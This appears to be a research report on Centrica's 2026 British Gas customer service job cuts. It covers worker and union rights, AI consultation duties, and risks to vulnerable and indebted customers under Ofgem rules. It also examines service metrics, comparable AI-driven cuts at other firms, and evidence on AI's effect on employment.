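If Centrica buys less of an offshore adviser's time, the contractor that employs her decides whether to move her to another client or dismiss her. She doesn't count towards the British threshold of 20, and Centrica owes her no redundancy pay. Her rights depend on her contract and usually on the law of the country where she works.

Her rights are not necessarily weaker on paper. Neither Centrica nor the news reports have named the countries, but India and South Africa both do a lot of call centre work for British companies. South African employers must consult as soon as they consider dismissing anyone for operational reasons, even if fewer than 20 jobs are at risk, and must pay at least a week's wages for each year of service. Indian law gives the workers it covers 15 days' average pay for each year of service. But wages in both countries are much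 lower than in Britain, so the payments are too.

If British Gas brought the work back to Britain, a contractor's employee overseas would have no right to move with it, because the British rules that transfer staff along with a service apply only to teams based in Great Britain. Some outsourcing contracts also guarantee a minimum volume of work or require the client to give notice before reducing it. These terms protect the contractor's income but not any particular worker's job.

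Centrica's policies on how suppliers treat their staff include freedom of association, and workers in the supply chain can raise concerns through a union or an anonymous whistleblowing service, according to Centrica's own answers in the Home Office's *CENTRICA PLC modern slavery statement summary (2026)*. Centrica also said it does not work with unions to monitor conditions, and its three priority risks concern electrical goods, solar panels and batteries, not call centres. Workers could use the reporting channels to complain about forced overtime, but the channels don't entitle them to a say in whether British Gas renews their employer's contract.

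### The unions and the talks so far

The GMB and what it calls a "sister union" negotiate pay for a group of British Gas staff called the Customer Experience and Sales Collective. The sister union is probably Unite, because the file name of the 2024 staff pay claim includes both unions' names. UNISON has also represented British Gas staff in earlier rounds of cuts. The support functions may have different arrangements.

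The GMB's statement in CXM on the 2026 cuts contains no specific demands. When British Gas planned 500 redundancies in 2019, UNISON wanted none to be compulsory and said staff should be able to move to other local sites, retrain or take voluntary severance, according to its *Job losses at British Gas ‘disappointing’* (2019). The unions may well be asking for much the same now.

UNISON complained that some staff learned of job cuts in 2019 from comments to the media. When British Gas announced 5,000 job cuts a year later, the union objected again, saying in its *British Gas Announcement* (2020) that it had received no advance notice and little detail.

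The 2020 restructuring led to the "fire and rehire" dispute. Centrica (2020) told MPs that its negotiations with the unions were meant to make it more competitive and able to "protect and grow jobs". It then dismissed almost 500 engineers who refused new contracts, by which time GMB members had held 43 days of strikes, according to Morningstar's *Union condemns mass sacking of British Gas engineers by Centrica*. In 2025 the GMB was still rejecting changes to agreements that had ended the dispute, and was preparing to ballot engineers on striking over pay. Customer service staff accepted a pay offer that spring by 78% to 22%, so relations with them may be easier.

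Centrica and the unions have apparently not published any agreement on the 2026 cuts, so it is unclear whether the talks have saved any jobs, ruled out compulsory redundancies or improved the payments. The legal minimum periods no longer prevent Centrica from making the cuts it announced in July. If consultation began on the day of the announcement, the 45 days ended on 6 September, and an adviser then given ten weeks' notice would have left in mid-November.

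The roughly 200 cuts that ПРАЙМ reported on 20 November could be at an earlier stage. If they are a new proposal and talks started that day, the first dismissals could take effect on 20 December, or on 4 January at a site losing 100 or more jobs.

### Whether employers must consult about AI

British employers have no general duty to consult staff before introducing AI. If Centrica gave its chatbot, Cosmo, the power to correct bills, the company would have to consult collectively only if it proposed enough redundancies as a result. It could leave posts empty for two years without ever having to consult collectively.

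Some narrower duties can apply sooner. Employers must consult union safety representatives about the health and safety consequences of new technology. In organisations with at least 50 employees, staff can also request a formal arrangement for being informed and consulted, which may cover major changes in how they work. The request normally needs the support of 2% of the workforce, or about 400 people in a company of 20,000.

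AI can also become part of redundancy talks if an employer uses it to select staff. If British Gas used its automated CallMiner scores to decide whom to make redundant, it would have to tell the representatives, who could question the scores' accuracy. Centrica has not said it plans to do this.

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation to which the GMB, UNISON and Unite belong, wants employers to have a broader duty, and published a draft bill in April 2024. Employers would have to assess the risks of AI systems that make important decisions about workers, and consult staff before using them. Workers could ask for an explanation of a decision and for a human to reconsider it. The bill was aimed mainly at software that helps to hire, manage or dismiss people. It would therefore suit systems that score advisers better than chatbots that talk to customers, though the chatbots may be the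 greater threat to advisers' jobs.

The Conservative government of the time preferred to rely on existing regulators. Labour promised before the 2024 election to require employers to consult and negotiate before introducing surveillance technology. That requirement could cover call scoring but probably not a customer chatbot. The Employment Rights Act 2025 includes neither Labour's promised requirement nor the TUC's wider proposal.

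Employers can reasonably object to a very broad duty to consult on AI, because almost every software update now includes some, and consulting on all of them would take time without protecting many jobs. Limiting the duty to systems likely to change or remove jobs would avoid most of that. Germany has a rule close to this. Employers there must tell the works council, a body elected by staff, when they plan to use AI in work processes, early enough to consider its suggestions. A similar rule in Britain would let British Gas advisers discuss a new chatbot before Centrica had decided how many advisers it needed.

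## What the cuts could mean for vulnerable customers

Most British Gas customers would lose little from a smaller customer service team if the app works and phone queues stay short. The risk is greater for people who can't use the app, or whose heating may go off if nobody notices they are in trouble. Ofgem treats customers as vulnerable if their circumstances make them much less able than most to protect their interests, or much more likely to suffer harm. A bereavement or job loss can be enough, so a customer can become vulnerable without their supplier knowing.

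### Who raised concerns

Few named organisations publicly connected the July cuts with vulnerable customers. IBTimes UK mentioned critics who feared that these customers would be left behind, but its summary didn't name any. CXM raised the same concern in its own analysis about older customers, people in financial difficulty and anyone whose problem doesn't fit a chatbot's script. The GMB's statement was about staff, and the End Fuel Poverty Coalition's response to the same results was about profits and household debt. Age UK (2026) warned two days before the announcement that older people often ration their heating, but it was responding to a tax cut on electricity bills.

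In September, Citizens Advice, the official consumer advocate for energy, called on providers of essential services to guarantee customers a route to human help, according to Eastern Eye's *What Happens When Banks and Energy Firms Put AI Between You* (2026). Almost half of people who had to use a chatbot found it unhelpful, and 44% of those who struggled to reach a person waited longer to have their problem resolved. The 44% figure covers only people who struggled to reach someone, so it doesn't show how common such delays are among all customers.

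Consumer bodies have made similar arguments about other industries. Which?'s *The impact of AI adoption for telecoms customers* warns that companies relying on chatbots may cut their human customer service, which could harm vulnerable people and anyone who isn't confident with digital technology. The Lending Standards Board, which oversees voluntary standards for lenders, found that the quality of webchats varies, particularly when they use AI or templates. Its deputy chief executive, Anna Roughley, said that customers who can't make themselves understood may stop looking for help, according to Credit Connect's *Financial services providers’ webchats are inconsistent in meeting customer needs*. If an energy supplier's customers gave up in this way, the supplier would record fewer contacts.

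### Who is at risk

About 1.6 million people in the UK live largely offline, according to the government's February 2025 digital inclusion plan. Many more have a phone or a computer but would struggle to use it to dispute a bill. If O'Shea's figure of 90% applies to households, about 745,000 British Gas households don't try a digital channel first.

Even confident internet users often want to talk to someone when the problem is serious. In research on public services, 55% of people preferred the phone for complex enquiries and 68% for urgent ones, according to Think Digital Partners' *People still want a human touch amid public sector's AI push* (2026). Email was the most popular channel for simple tasks.

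Disabled and older customers have different needs. A customer with poor eyesight may depend on the phone, while someone who is deaf or finds calls frightening may be better off with web chat. British Gas also offers SignVideo, which connects customers to a sign language interpreter. Replacing some calls with chat could help some vulnerable customers, as long as the phone line remains for the others.

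People in debt are a large and growing group. In February 2026, the trade body Energy UK estimated that households owed suppliers £5.5 billion and could owe about £7 billion by the end of the year, according to GB News' *British Gas sounds alarm as household energy debt tops £1billion*. Four years earlier, the total was about £1.2 billion. Many of these customers have no spare money to repay what they owe. In 2019, people who went to Citizens Advice about debt had an average of £20 a month left after paying for essentials, but since 2022 the average has been a shortfall (Citizens Advice, 2026).

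Customers with prepayment meters can come to harm fastest, because their gas or electricity stops when their credit runs out. Roughly four million British households pay this way. A prepayment customer who waits three days for an answer may spend those days without heating, while a direct debit customer would face a larger debt.

The Priority Services Register is supposed to help suppliers find many of these people. Each supplier keeps its own list, which is free to join, of customers with particular needs, such as pensioners, disabled people, families with young children and people who rely on powered medical equipment. They can get help such as large-print bills, regular meter readings and advance notice of planned power cuts. More than a quarter of household electricity customers were on the register by the early 2020s. At that rate, British Gas would have nearly two million on its list.

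The register has two weaknesses as a way to decide who gets to speak to a person. Customers normally join by contacting their supplier, as Ofgem's *Join your supplier's Priority Services Register* explains, so people who find that hardest may not be on it. Debt alone is not one of the usual grounds for joining, so a system that gave everyone on the register a human adviser would still leave many people who can't pay their bills with a chatbot.

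### What Ofgem requires

Ofgem sets conditions that a company must meet to keep its licence to supply energy. For a customer who falls behind with her bills, the main protections work roughly like this:

1. The supplier must be easy to contact by more than one method, with extended opening hours. It must give priority to vulnerable customers and to people acting for them, and offer help at any hour if a fault cuts off a customer's supply.
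2. It must look for signs that a customer is vulnerable and offer her a place on the Priority Services Register if she qualifies.
3. If she misses two monthly payments in a row, or one quarterly payment, it must contact her to check whether she is struggling.
4. If she is, it must offer other ways to pay, such as instalments or deductions from benefits, and take account of what she can afford when it sets repayments.
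5. If she has a prepayment meter, it must try to spot when she goes without energy. It must offer emergency credit and keep the supply on overnight and at weekends, and it should consider extra credit if she is vulnerable.
6. Before it fits a prepayment meter without her consent, it must try to contact her at least ten times and make a welfare visit. It can't do so at all if, for instance, someone in the home depends on powered medical equipment.

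These duties apply whether customers deal with a person or a program, so British Gas is responsible if its chatbot, Cosmo, fails to pick up a customer's plea for help.

Ofgem's May 2025 guidance on AI is voluntary good practice and creates no new duties. Companies are meant to make someone accountable for each AI system, assess its risks, keep suitable human oversight and let people challenge harmful results. Consumer research for Ofgem (2024) identified customer service chatbots as one way AI affects households, and vulnerable people as especially exposed to AI's risks. A supplier would not break its licence just by ignoring the guidance, but it might if a customer suffered as a result.

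In June 2026, Ofgem proposed changes to licence conditions, including those on fair treatment, the Priority Services Register, payment difficulties and prepayment meters (*Notice of statutory consultation on a proposal to modify the standard conditions*, 2026). The notice describes only minor drafting changes, the removal of outdated conditions and the moving of definitions, which should not weaken the six protections above.

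Ofgem's proposed licence changes also could not have explained anything in the July announcement, because Ofgem accepted comments until 22 July, the day before Centrica's results, and any changes would take effect at least 56 days after a decision. The more important changes may come later, because Ofgem wants the licence "streamlined ahead of any further changes".

None of these rules expressly gives every customer a right to speak to a person, and Citizens Advice called for such a guarantee in September. Two general laws offer partial protection. Data protection law lets people ask for human intervention when a company makes a significant decision about them entirely by automated means. That might cover a chatbot's refusal of a payment plan, but probably not its failure to mention one. The Equality Act 2010 requires companies to make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers, which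 for some could mean a phone line staffed by people.

Spain has gone further with a law, passed in December 2025, that entitles customers of large companies and essential services, including energy, to ask for a human instead of an automated system. Compliance with a similar British rule would be easy to check, but the rule would be of little use without a limit on waiting times.

### A customer who cannot pay

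Suppose a customer owes British Gas £600 and has just had her working hours cut. At 7pm on a weekday, she opens a web chat and writes, "Can I pay this next month instead? Need to keep the heating on for my son's chest." The chat is the only way to reach the company's general customer service at that hour. According to Citizens Advice, the main phone line closes at 6pm on weekdays and 2pm on Saturdays, while web chat runs until 8pm on weekdays and 5pm on Saturdays. Neither opens on Sundays.

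An AI agent could treat her message as a request to move a payment date and grant it in seconds. The chat would count as resolved, and she might give it a good rating. But she can't pay next month either, and her son's illness may qualify the household for the Priority Services Register.

| Stage | What the system could miss | When a person should take over |
|---|---|---|
| She explains the problem | Illness mentioned in passing | At any sign of a health risk or a lost supply |
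| It checks her identity | A relative may be writing for her | If the check fails |
| It asks what she can afford | She may agree to anything to end the chat | If her essentials cost more than her income |
| It offers a plan | £50 a month clears the debt in a year, but she has £10 | If no standard plan is affordable |
| She misses a payment | Routine debt letters start automatically | Before any step towards a prepayment meter |

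She probably won't ask for the right kind of help by name. Responding to a National Audit Office report in June, Liz Bayram of AdviceUK (2026), a network of advice charities, said that too many people struggling with household bills don't know support exists. The system therefore has to bring up the register and affordable repayments itself. A language model may do this better than a scripted chatbot, because it can connect "my son's chest" with a health condition even though she never says "vulnerable".

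The supplier also has to decide how readily the AI agent should hand chats over to advisers. Suppose 1,000 people start a chat about paying, and 100 of them need extra help. On a strict setting, the agent hands over 90 of the 100 and 180 of the other 900, so advisers receive 270 chats. On a more cautious setting, it hands over 98 of the 100 and 360 of the others, so advisers receive 458. Finding the extra eight people means 188 more conversations. At 15 minutes each, those take 47 hours, more than a full working week for one adviser.

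These numbers are invented, but any supplier that screens customers this way faces the same trade-off. Staff cuts make the strict setting more tempting, because the supplier spends nothing that week on the eight people it misses. Managers would also struggle to notice the mistake, since all eight chats ended without a complaint.

Customers who reach a human adviser may still not be treated well. Citizens Advice Scotland runs the Extra Help Unit, an official service that takes on energy complaints from vulnerable people across Great Britain. One customer quoted in the charity's *The Energy Brief* (2026) described having to explain in several different ways that they couldn't afford to top up, which was "very draining and put me off ringing them again". Advisers need enough time to listen and the authority to add credit or pause a debt. If self-service does remove the easy calls, the remaining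 advisers could have more time for this, but only if Centrica cuts their numbers by less than the work falls.

### Centrica's assurance

Centrica says customers who can't manage with digital channels will still reach a person, according to CXM. CXM gave no details of how this would work, such as a dedicated phone line, a maximum wait, a rule for handovers or a minimum number of specialist staff. In its statement to STV News, Centrica promised customers "the service they want" but did not mention vulnerable customers.

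British Gas has made commitments on debt collection since the prepayment meter scandal. It is setting up a panel to advise on how it treats vulnerable customers in debt, and by May 2026 it had not resumed fitting prepayment meters under warrant, which it suspended in February 2023, Alliance News reported. Neither commitment gives a customer with an urgent problem a way to bypass the chatbot.

The scandal also shows how customers can be harmed when a supplier fails to spot vulnerability. Between 2018 and 2023, British Gas made errors in identifying some vulnerable customers who should have been exempt from forced meter installation, according to DirectorsTalk's *Ofgem closes British Gas prepayment meter investigation*, which reproduces Centrica's announcement. Citizens Advice said many of those affected were left without heat in winter because they couldn't afford to top up. Eastern Eye reported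 that British Gas expected to pay up to £112 million in compensation. That is several times what the 1,300 job cuts might save in a year.

Those errors happened when British Gas had more staff and before today's AI agents were available. A good automated check might have caught some of them, for example by searching old call notes for mentions of an oxygen machine before anybody applied for a warrant. British Gas could use AI this way without putting a chatbot between the customer and an adviser.

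British Gas' *Our customer service and complaints performance* says the company was "recruiting more front-line agents again this quarter" in April to June 2026, even though Centrica announced the first 500 cuts in that quarter. The company may have been hiring for some teams while planning cuts in others, or the sentence may have been left over from an earlier quarter's report. Staff numbers by team would show which explanation is right and whether the specialist debt and vulnerability teams are losing people.

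### How good the service is now

O'Shea told investors that customer satisfaction was at a record high, while Centrica called it "strong" in its results release. Citizens Advice ranked British Gas 14th for April to June 2026, with an overall score of 2.61 out of 5. Both assessments can be right because they measure different things.

| Measure | Latest result | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Net promoter score | +34 | Ratings from customers after they deal with British Gas |
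| Trustpilot | 4.4 out of 5 | Reviews by customers who choose to write one |
| British Gas's own complaints count | 944 per 100,000 accounts | Complaints made to the company |
| Citizens Advice complaints score | 1.0 out of 5 | Complaints that reach outside bodies |
| Citizens Advice waiting score | 4.2 out of 5 | Response times by phone and other channels |

The first two measures leave out people who gave up. British Gas says its net promoter score of +34 means that 58% of customers are happy with it. If those 58% would strongly recommend the company, then 24% would not recommend it, because the score is the first percentage minus the second. The Trustpilot score rose only slightly, from 4.3 a year earlier, and a customer who has just had her boiler repaired may be more likely to leave a review than one who is avoiding letters about debt.

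Citizens Advice's complaints score counts cases that reach its consumer helpline, the Extra Help Unit, Advice Direct Scotland or the Energy Ombudsman (*How the scores are worked out*). British Gas had 68.8 of these cases per 10,000 customers. People who contact these bodies have often already failed to get help from their supplier, so the score is more relevant to vulnerable customers than a satisfaction survey is. However, it misses people who don't know where to get help.

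British Gas scores 4.2 for waiting times, ahead of third-placed E.ON Next on 3.6. The phone part of the score uses an average and excludes sales lines. If 95 callers wait one minute and five wait 20 minutes, the average is still under two minutes. Time spent using a chatbot before joining the queue may not count. British Gas also scores 5 out of 5 for "customer commitments", but suppliers earn those points by joining voluntary schemes, one of which promises better support for vulnerable customers.

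Citizens Advice changed its method for the last quarter of 2025, adding measures of billing accuracy and working smart meters, so its rankings can't show a long trend either. In that quarter British Gas ranked last among the six largest suppliers, 1.5 stars behind Octopus, according to Citizens Advice's *Fourteen million households served by suppliers with below average customer service*.

British Gas's own complaints figures go back further, and they have improved a lot. Scottish Gas' *Our customer service and complaints performance*, which carries the same report as the British Gas page, shows the rate falling by 21% in a year to its lowest since the summer of 2020. That left British Gas just above the average of 919 for large suppliers in Ofgem's *Customer service data*, whose rate had fallen by 12%. Multiplying the total by the share for each type of complaint gives a less comfortable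 result:

| Type of complaint | Per 100,000 accounts, April–June 2025 | April–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 548 | 481 | −12% |
| Payments | 250 | 189 | −25% |
| Customer service | 131 | 76 | −42% |
| Metering | 119 | 38 | −68% |
| Credit management | 72 | 113 | +58% |

Complaints about credit management, which is how a supplier handles debts and late payment, rose while every other type in the table fell. The published shares are rounded, so the true rise could be from about 40% to 80%. Higher debts and tougher debt collection probably explain much of it. The job cuts can't have caused it, because Centrica had only just announced the first of them. But Centrica is cutting customer service staff while more customers are unhappy with how it treats people in debt.

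Complaints are also taking longer to resolve. British Gas settled 42.5% of them by the end of the next working day, down from 48.4% a year earlier and the lowest share since early 2020. This may be because there are fewer easy complaints, just as there are fewer easy calls when customers use an app. If the percentages apply to complaints received, the number that took longer than that fell from about 78,000 to 69,000.

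### Which figures would reveal harm

By mid-November, Citizens Advice had not published British Gas's scores for July to September. Across the whole market, Ofgem reports 936 complaints per 100,000 accounts in that quarter, the same as in the previous one. The British Gas scores for July to September will be of little use for judging the cuts, since few of the people affected could have left by then. The October to December scores should be more useful, and those for January to March more useful still, because the price cap rises by £443 in January. During the last energy crisis, quarterly complaints to British Gas rose from about 154,000 in the summer of 2021 to 349,000 at the end of 2022.

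Overall satisfaction scores could hide harm to a minority of customers. Suppose 10% of customers are vulnerable and their satisfaction falls from 70% to 50%, while everyone else's rises from 70% to 73%. The overall score would rise from 70% to 70.7%.

Ofgem's regular survey avoids some of this because it also includes questions about support for people in need, according to the *Energy Consumer Satisfaction Survey Findings Report January 2026* (2026). Ofgem's *Customers' satisfaction with their supplier* (2026) shows that the January survey included 1,170 British Gas customers. If a quarter of them were on the Priority Services Register, the margin of error for that group of about 290 people would be roughly six percentage points either way. A sample that size would show a collapse in service but could easily miss a gradual decline.

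British Gas holds better evidence. It could report how many customers abandon a chat, how long they wait after asking for a person and how often they come back with the same problem, comparing those on the register with everyone else. For people in debt, the share of repayment plans that fail within three months would show whether the plans were affordable. The most direct measure would come from prepayment customers' smart meters, which can record when the credit ran out and how long the supply stayed off. If these interruptions grew longer while contact from the same households fell, the drop in contact would be a warning sign.

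## What happened at other companies that cut customer service staff

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI system had reduced the number of calls. A month later the bank admitted it still needed the staff. Klarna and Salesforce made much larger cuts and have mostly kept them in place. Octopus Energy, the company most like British Gas, uses AI for customers' emails but says it doesn't intend to replace anyone.

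### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

The AI system was a voice bot that answered phone calls. The bank said the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. The Finance Sector Union called the bank's explanation an "outright lie", according to National Technology News' *CommBank reverses plans to replace call centre roles with AI*. The union said calls were increasing, and managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. It took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

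The bank then told Information Age that it had been wrong to think it no longer needed the jobs. It let the 45 people keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave, according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*.

Both sides could have been right about the calls, because a bot can take 2,000 calls a week while the total still rises if customers have more reasons to ring. But 2,000 calls would not have justified the cuts. On the assumptions used earlier for an adviser's working week, 2,000 ten-minute calls keep about 14 people busy. To occupy 45 people, each call would have to last more than half an hour. Staff could see that calls were still coming in, though the bank may have counted other savings too.

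### Klarna

Klarna is a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments. Early in 2024 it launched a chat assistant that runs on OpenAI's models. The assistant handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, about two-thirds of the total, CX Dive reported. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the chief executive, said it was doing the work of 700 people.

Finextra reported that Klarna's workforce had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year because it wasn't replacing people who left, and that Siemiatkowski wanted to reduce it to 2,000. Those figures cover the whole company, including engineers and marketing staff. Other firms' employees do much of Klarna's customer service, so many of the jobs the assistant replaced probably never appeared in Klarna's headcount.

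In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had paid too much attention to cost and ended up with "lower quality", Fortune (2025) reported. The company started recruiting people to answer customers again, but this was a fairly small retreat from AI. The recruits were freelancers, Klarna still didn't replace employees who left, and the assistant still handled two-thirds of enquiries. One aim was to replace the thousands of outsourced workers with a new kind of adviser. By early 2026 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

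Klarna's assistant probably did a smaller share of the work than its share of the chats suggests. If 700 full-time staff had handled its 2.3 million chats a month, each would have handled about 3,300, with about three minutes for each chat. Either many of the chats were trivial or advisers handled several at once. Klarna also reported 25% fewer repeat enquiries, which is better evidence that the assistant solved problems than the number of chats it handled.

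### Salesforce

Salesforce sells software that companies use to deal with their customers, including an AI agent called Agentforce. It uses Agentforce on its own support site, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, called the company "customer zero" for the product, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*. Benioff therefore had a commercial reason to credit AI with the job cuts.

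In 2025 Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff said he had cut the company's support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads" (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). AI agents and human staff had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with almost the same satisfaction scores.

Salesforce then gave a milder account, saying that Agentforce had reduced support cases, that the company no longer needed to fill support engineer vacancies, and that it had moved hundreds of people to other departments, according to VCPost's *Salesforce Workforce Shrinks as Marc Benioff Credits AI for Handling Support Calls* (2025). If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, more than 3,000 of the 4,000 jobs went in some other way, and the statement doesn't show how many people left by choice.

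Salesforce's 44% cut in customer service jobs roughly matches the share of staff conversations that AI may have removed. Agentforce resolved 63% of its conversations, according to Salesforce. At that rate, it would have resolved about 945,000 of its 1.5 million conversations, and the rest probably went to staff. If the 1.5 million conversations that staff handled already include the ones Agentforce passed on, AI removed about 39% of the conversations staff would otherwise have handled. AI usually takes the easier questions, so its share of the work would be smaller still, and some of the job cuts probably had other causes.

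A year after the launch, Salesforce was still describing the change as a success and did not mention rehiring.

### Sky

Sky, the British broadcaster and broadband company, put about 2,000 contact centre jobs at risk in 2025. It proposed closing centres in Stockport, Sheffield and Leeds, and said customers increasingly wanted to deal with simple matters online. O'Shea gave a similar reason for the cuts at British Gas, which is cutting jobs in two of those places.

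CXM's report on British Gas compares it with Sky, but names no AI system at Sky and doesn't give the number of people who eventually left. An employer closing a site normally puts everybody there at risk, then moves some of them to other jobs, so the 2,000 figure for Sky is not a count of dismissals. Sky is therefore weak evidence about AI in either direction.

### Octopus Energy

Octopus turned to generative AI because it had too few staff. Greg Jackson told a conference that the number and length of calls both doubled during the energy crisis, according to Industrial News' *Generative AI has ‘turbocharged the power of the human’*. That quadrupled the workload, and Jackson said Octopus could not hire fast enough. In 2023, he said AI was doing the work of more than 200 people. Much of this was work that Octopus had nobody to do, so the figure does not mean that 200 people had lost their jobs.

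The company's newest system, Arlo, answers customers' emails about simple matters such as payment dates and tariff renewals. In a three-month trial it handled about 8,000 emails a week, or 4% of those Octopus receives in Britain, according to Octopus Energy (2026). If each email would have taken an adviser five minutes, Arlo did the work of about 28 people.

Customers gave Arlo a satisfaction score of 76%, against 72% for staff. Octopus says it compared similar emails, which makes this a fairer test than Jackson's figures from 2023. But Arlo gets only routine questions. Emails from vulnerable customers and complex complaints go straight to staff, and any customer can ask for a person.

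Octopus says it built Arlo to support its staff, not replace them. Its announcement gives no staff numbers, so it doesn't show whether the company is hiring fewer people than it would without AI. Octopus also plans to offer Arlo to more customers. At 40% of emails instead of 4%, the same calculation gives about 280 jobs' worth of work, and keeping all the staff would then depend on how fast the company grew.

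### Is customer service employment falling?

A few well-known companies can't show what is happening to customer service jobs as a whole. The most detailed evidence comes from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

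The researchers ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and divided them into five groups. Customer service representatives are the second-largest occupation in the most exposed group. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline result compares the two:

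1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still rose by about 4%.

Employers in the study mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Call centres could shrink quickly this way because their turnover is high. The research firm Forrester puts it at an average of 60% a year, according to Nicastro's *AI Will Eliminate Nearly Half of All Customer Service Jobs by 2030*. At that rate, a call centre could lose 14% of its staff in about three months just by not replacing people who leave, and the people who lost out would be applicants.

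The study includes a chart for customer service but gives no percentage for it, and the 19% covers young workers in a range of occupations, including accounting and programming. The study also stresses that it has not shown AI to be the cause. Occupations exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic and were already declining relative to other occupations before ChatGPT. By late 2022 they were back to about their 2018–19 relative position, and they have since fallen well below it, so a return to normal can't explain the whole drop.

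Education is harder to rule out. Once the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 to 9 percentage points. This could mean that something else is hurting young graduates, or that AI is best at the kind of work graduates do. But many call centre jobs don't require a degree, and the researchers found a similar split among occupations with few graduates.

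The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points at ADP's clients but 2 points in a large official survey, too small to distinguish from zero. ADP's payroll sample contains too many large employers to represent the whole economy, but that may make it fairly well suited to a comparison with Centrica.

Other researchers have found different causes or no effect. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) found that the decline in these jobs began before ChatGPT's release. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that adverts for exposed jobs began to fall when American interest rates went up, also before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that allowing for interest rates barely changes their result, and that the gap kept growing after rates had peaked. But their measure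 of which jobs suffer from high rates uses pre-2020 data and mostly captures effects on goods production, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

National studies from Denmark and the United States found no clear link between AI and total employment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This is compatible with the payroll study, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of its sample, so even a large fall in their employment barely changes the total.

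The same report cites a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, especially for junior jobs. This is closer to British Gas's situation, but the report does not single out call centres. Britain's main official vacancy survey doesn't help much either, because it sorts jobs by the employer's industry, so a vacancy for a British Gas adviser counts as an energy job, while the same vacancy at an outsourcing firm counts under business services. The evidence for a fall in call centre employment is therefore mainly American.

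American job adverts do point to weaker demand for customer service staff. Adverts for these jobs are about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while adverts for all jobs are above theirs, according to Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market*. Forrester thinks automation is part of the reason. But fewer adverts don't necessarily mean fewer staff. The payroll study found that people in all kinds of jobs have become less likely to leave, and employers have fewer vacancies to advertise when fewer people leave.

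### What Forrester's 49% counts

The forecast CXM quoted comes from Forrester's *AI Will Reshape Customer Service Jobs In Dramatic Ways*, which predicts that AI will eliminate 49% of current customer service jobs by 2030. Forrester also expects new jobs in the same departments, such as supervising AI agents, so the net loss should be smaller than 49%.

Forrester has also modelled a large call centre, which Nicastro describes in detail. In the model, staff numbers fall from 1,191 to 880 after two years and 504 after five, a net fall of 58%. This is higher than the 49% figure because Forrester expects the biggest centres to lose the largest share of their staff. It expects smaller centres, which mostly serve other businesses with more complicated problems, to lose a smaller share.

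| Job in the model call centre | Today | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 1,000 | 600 | 200 |
| Supervisors and managers | 100 | 67 | 40 |
| Relationship managers | 0 | 50 | 75 |
| Subject experts | 0 | 40 | 100 |

In the model, AI deals with 80% of enquiries without a person after five years, and the number of representatives also falls by exactly 80%. This implies that the remaining enquiries take no longer than those AI takes over. If they took three times as long, they would make up 43% of the original work, and the centre would need about 430 representatives, more than twice as many as in the model.

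Forrester itself warns that "estimates for job shrinkage are all over the place" and that many call centres won't reach the projected rates of automation. Several of its reasons apply to an energy supplier, including regulation, safety, and software that doesn't connect to older billing systems. Forrester's *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* also forecasts a much smaller loss across the whole American economy, with 6% of jobs lost to AI and automation by 2030.

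British Gas is cutting customer operations jobs more slowly than the 49% forecast implies. A 49% loss over the four years from 2026 would be about 15% a year, while British Gas's 14% cut over two years is about 7% a year. If Centrica kept that pace until 2030, it would cut about a quarter of these jobs.

### What Gartner found and what it predicted

In Gartner's (2025) October 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders around the world, only 20% said they had reduced the number of advisers because of AI. Another 55% said they were serving more customers with stable staffing. AI may still have saved labour at those companies by letting them serve the extra customers without hiring more advisers.

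Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (2025) found that over 80% of organisations in its survey expected to reduce their number of advisers. In April, Gartner (2026) published more results from the same survey, reporting that 31% had made layoffs because of AI or planned to do so by March 2027, and that 63% were reducing staff gradually by not replacing leavers.

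The 63% and the 55% who reported stable staffing add up to 118%, so at least 18% of the leaders must have given both answers, which are hard to reconcile. The 63% therefore probably includes companies that planned to leave vacancies unfilled but had not yet started. Centrica is using both methods, but it belongs with the 31% only if AI is behind its redundancies, which O'Shea denies.

Other Gartner figures often quoted alongside these results are forecasts. In June, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 half of the organisations expecting to make large cuts to their customer service staff would abandon those plans. It cited a poll of 163 leaders in which 95% intended to keep some human advisers. The poll is weak support for the prediction, because a company can cut 80% of its advisers and still keep some.

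In February 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that had attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work by 2027, under different job titles. It argued that AI wasn't "mature enough" to replace human advisers, and that most recent cuts had more to do with the economy than with AI. AI agents have improved a great deal since Gartner ran its survey, so the argument about maturity is weaker now.

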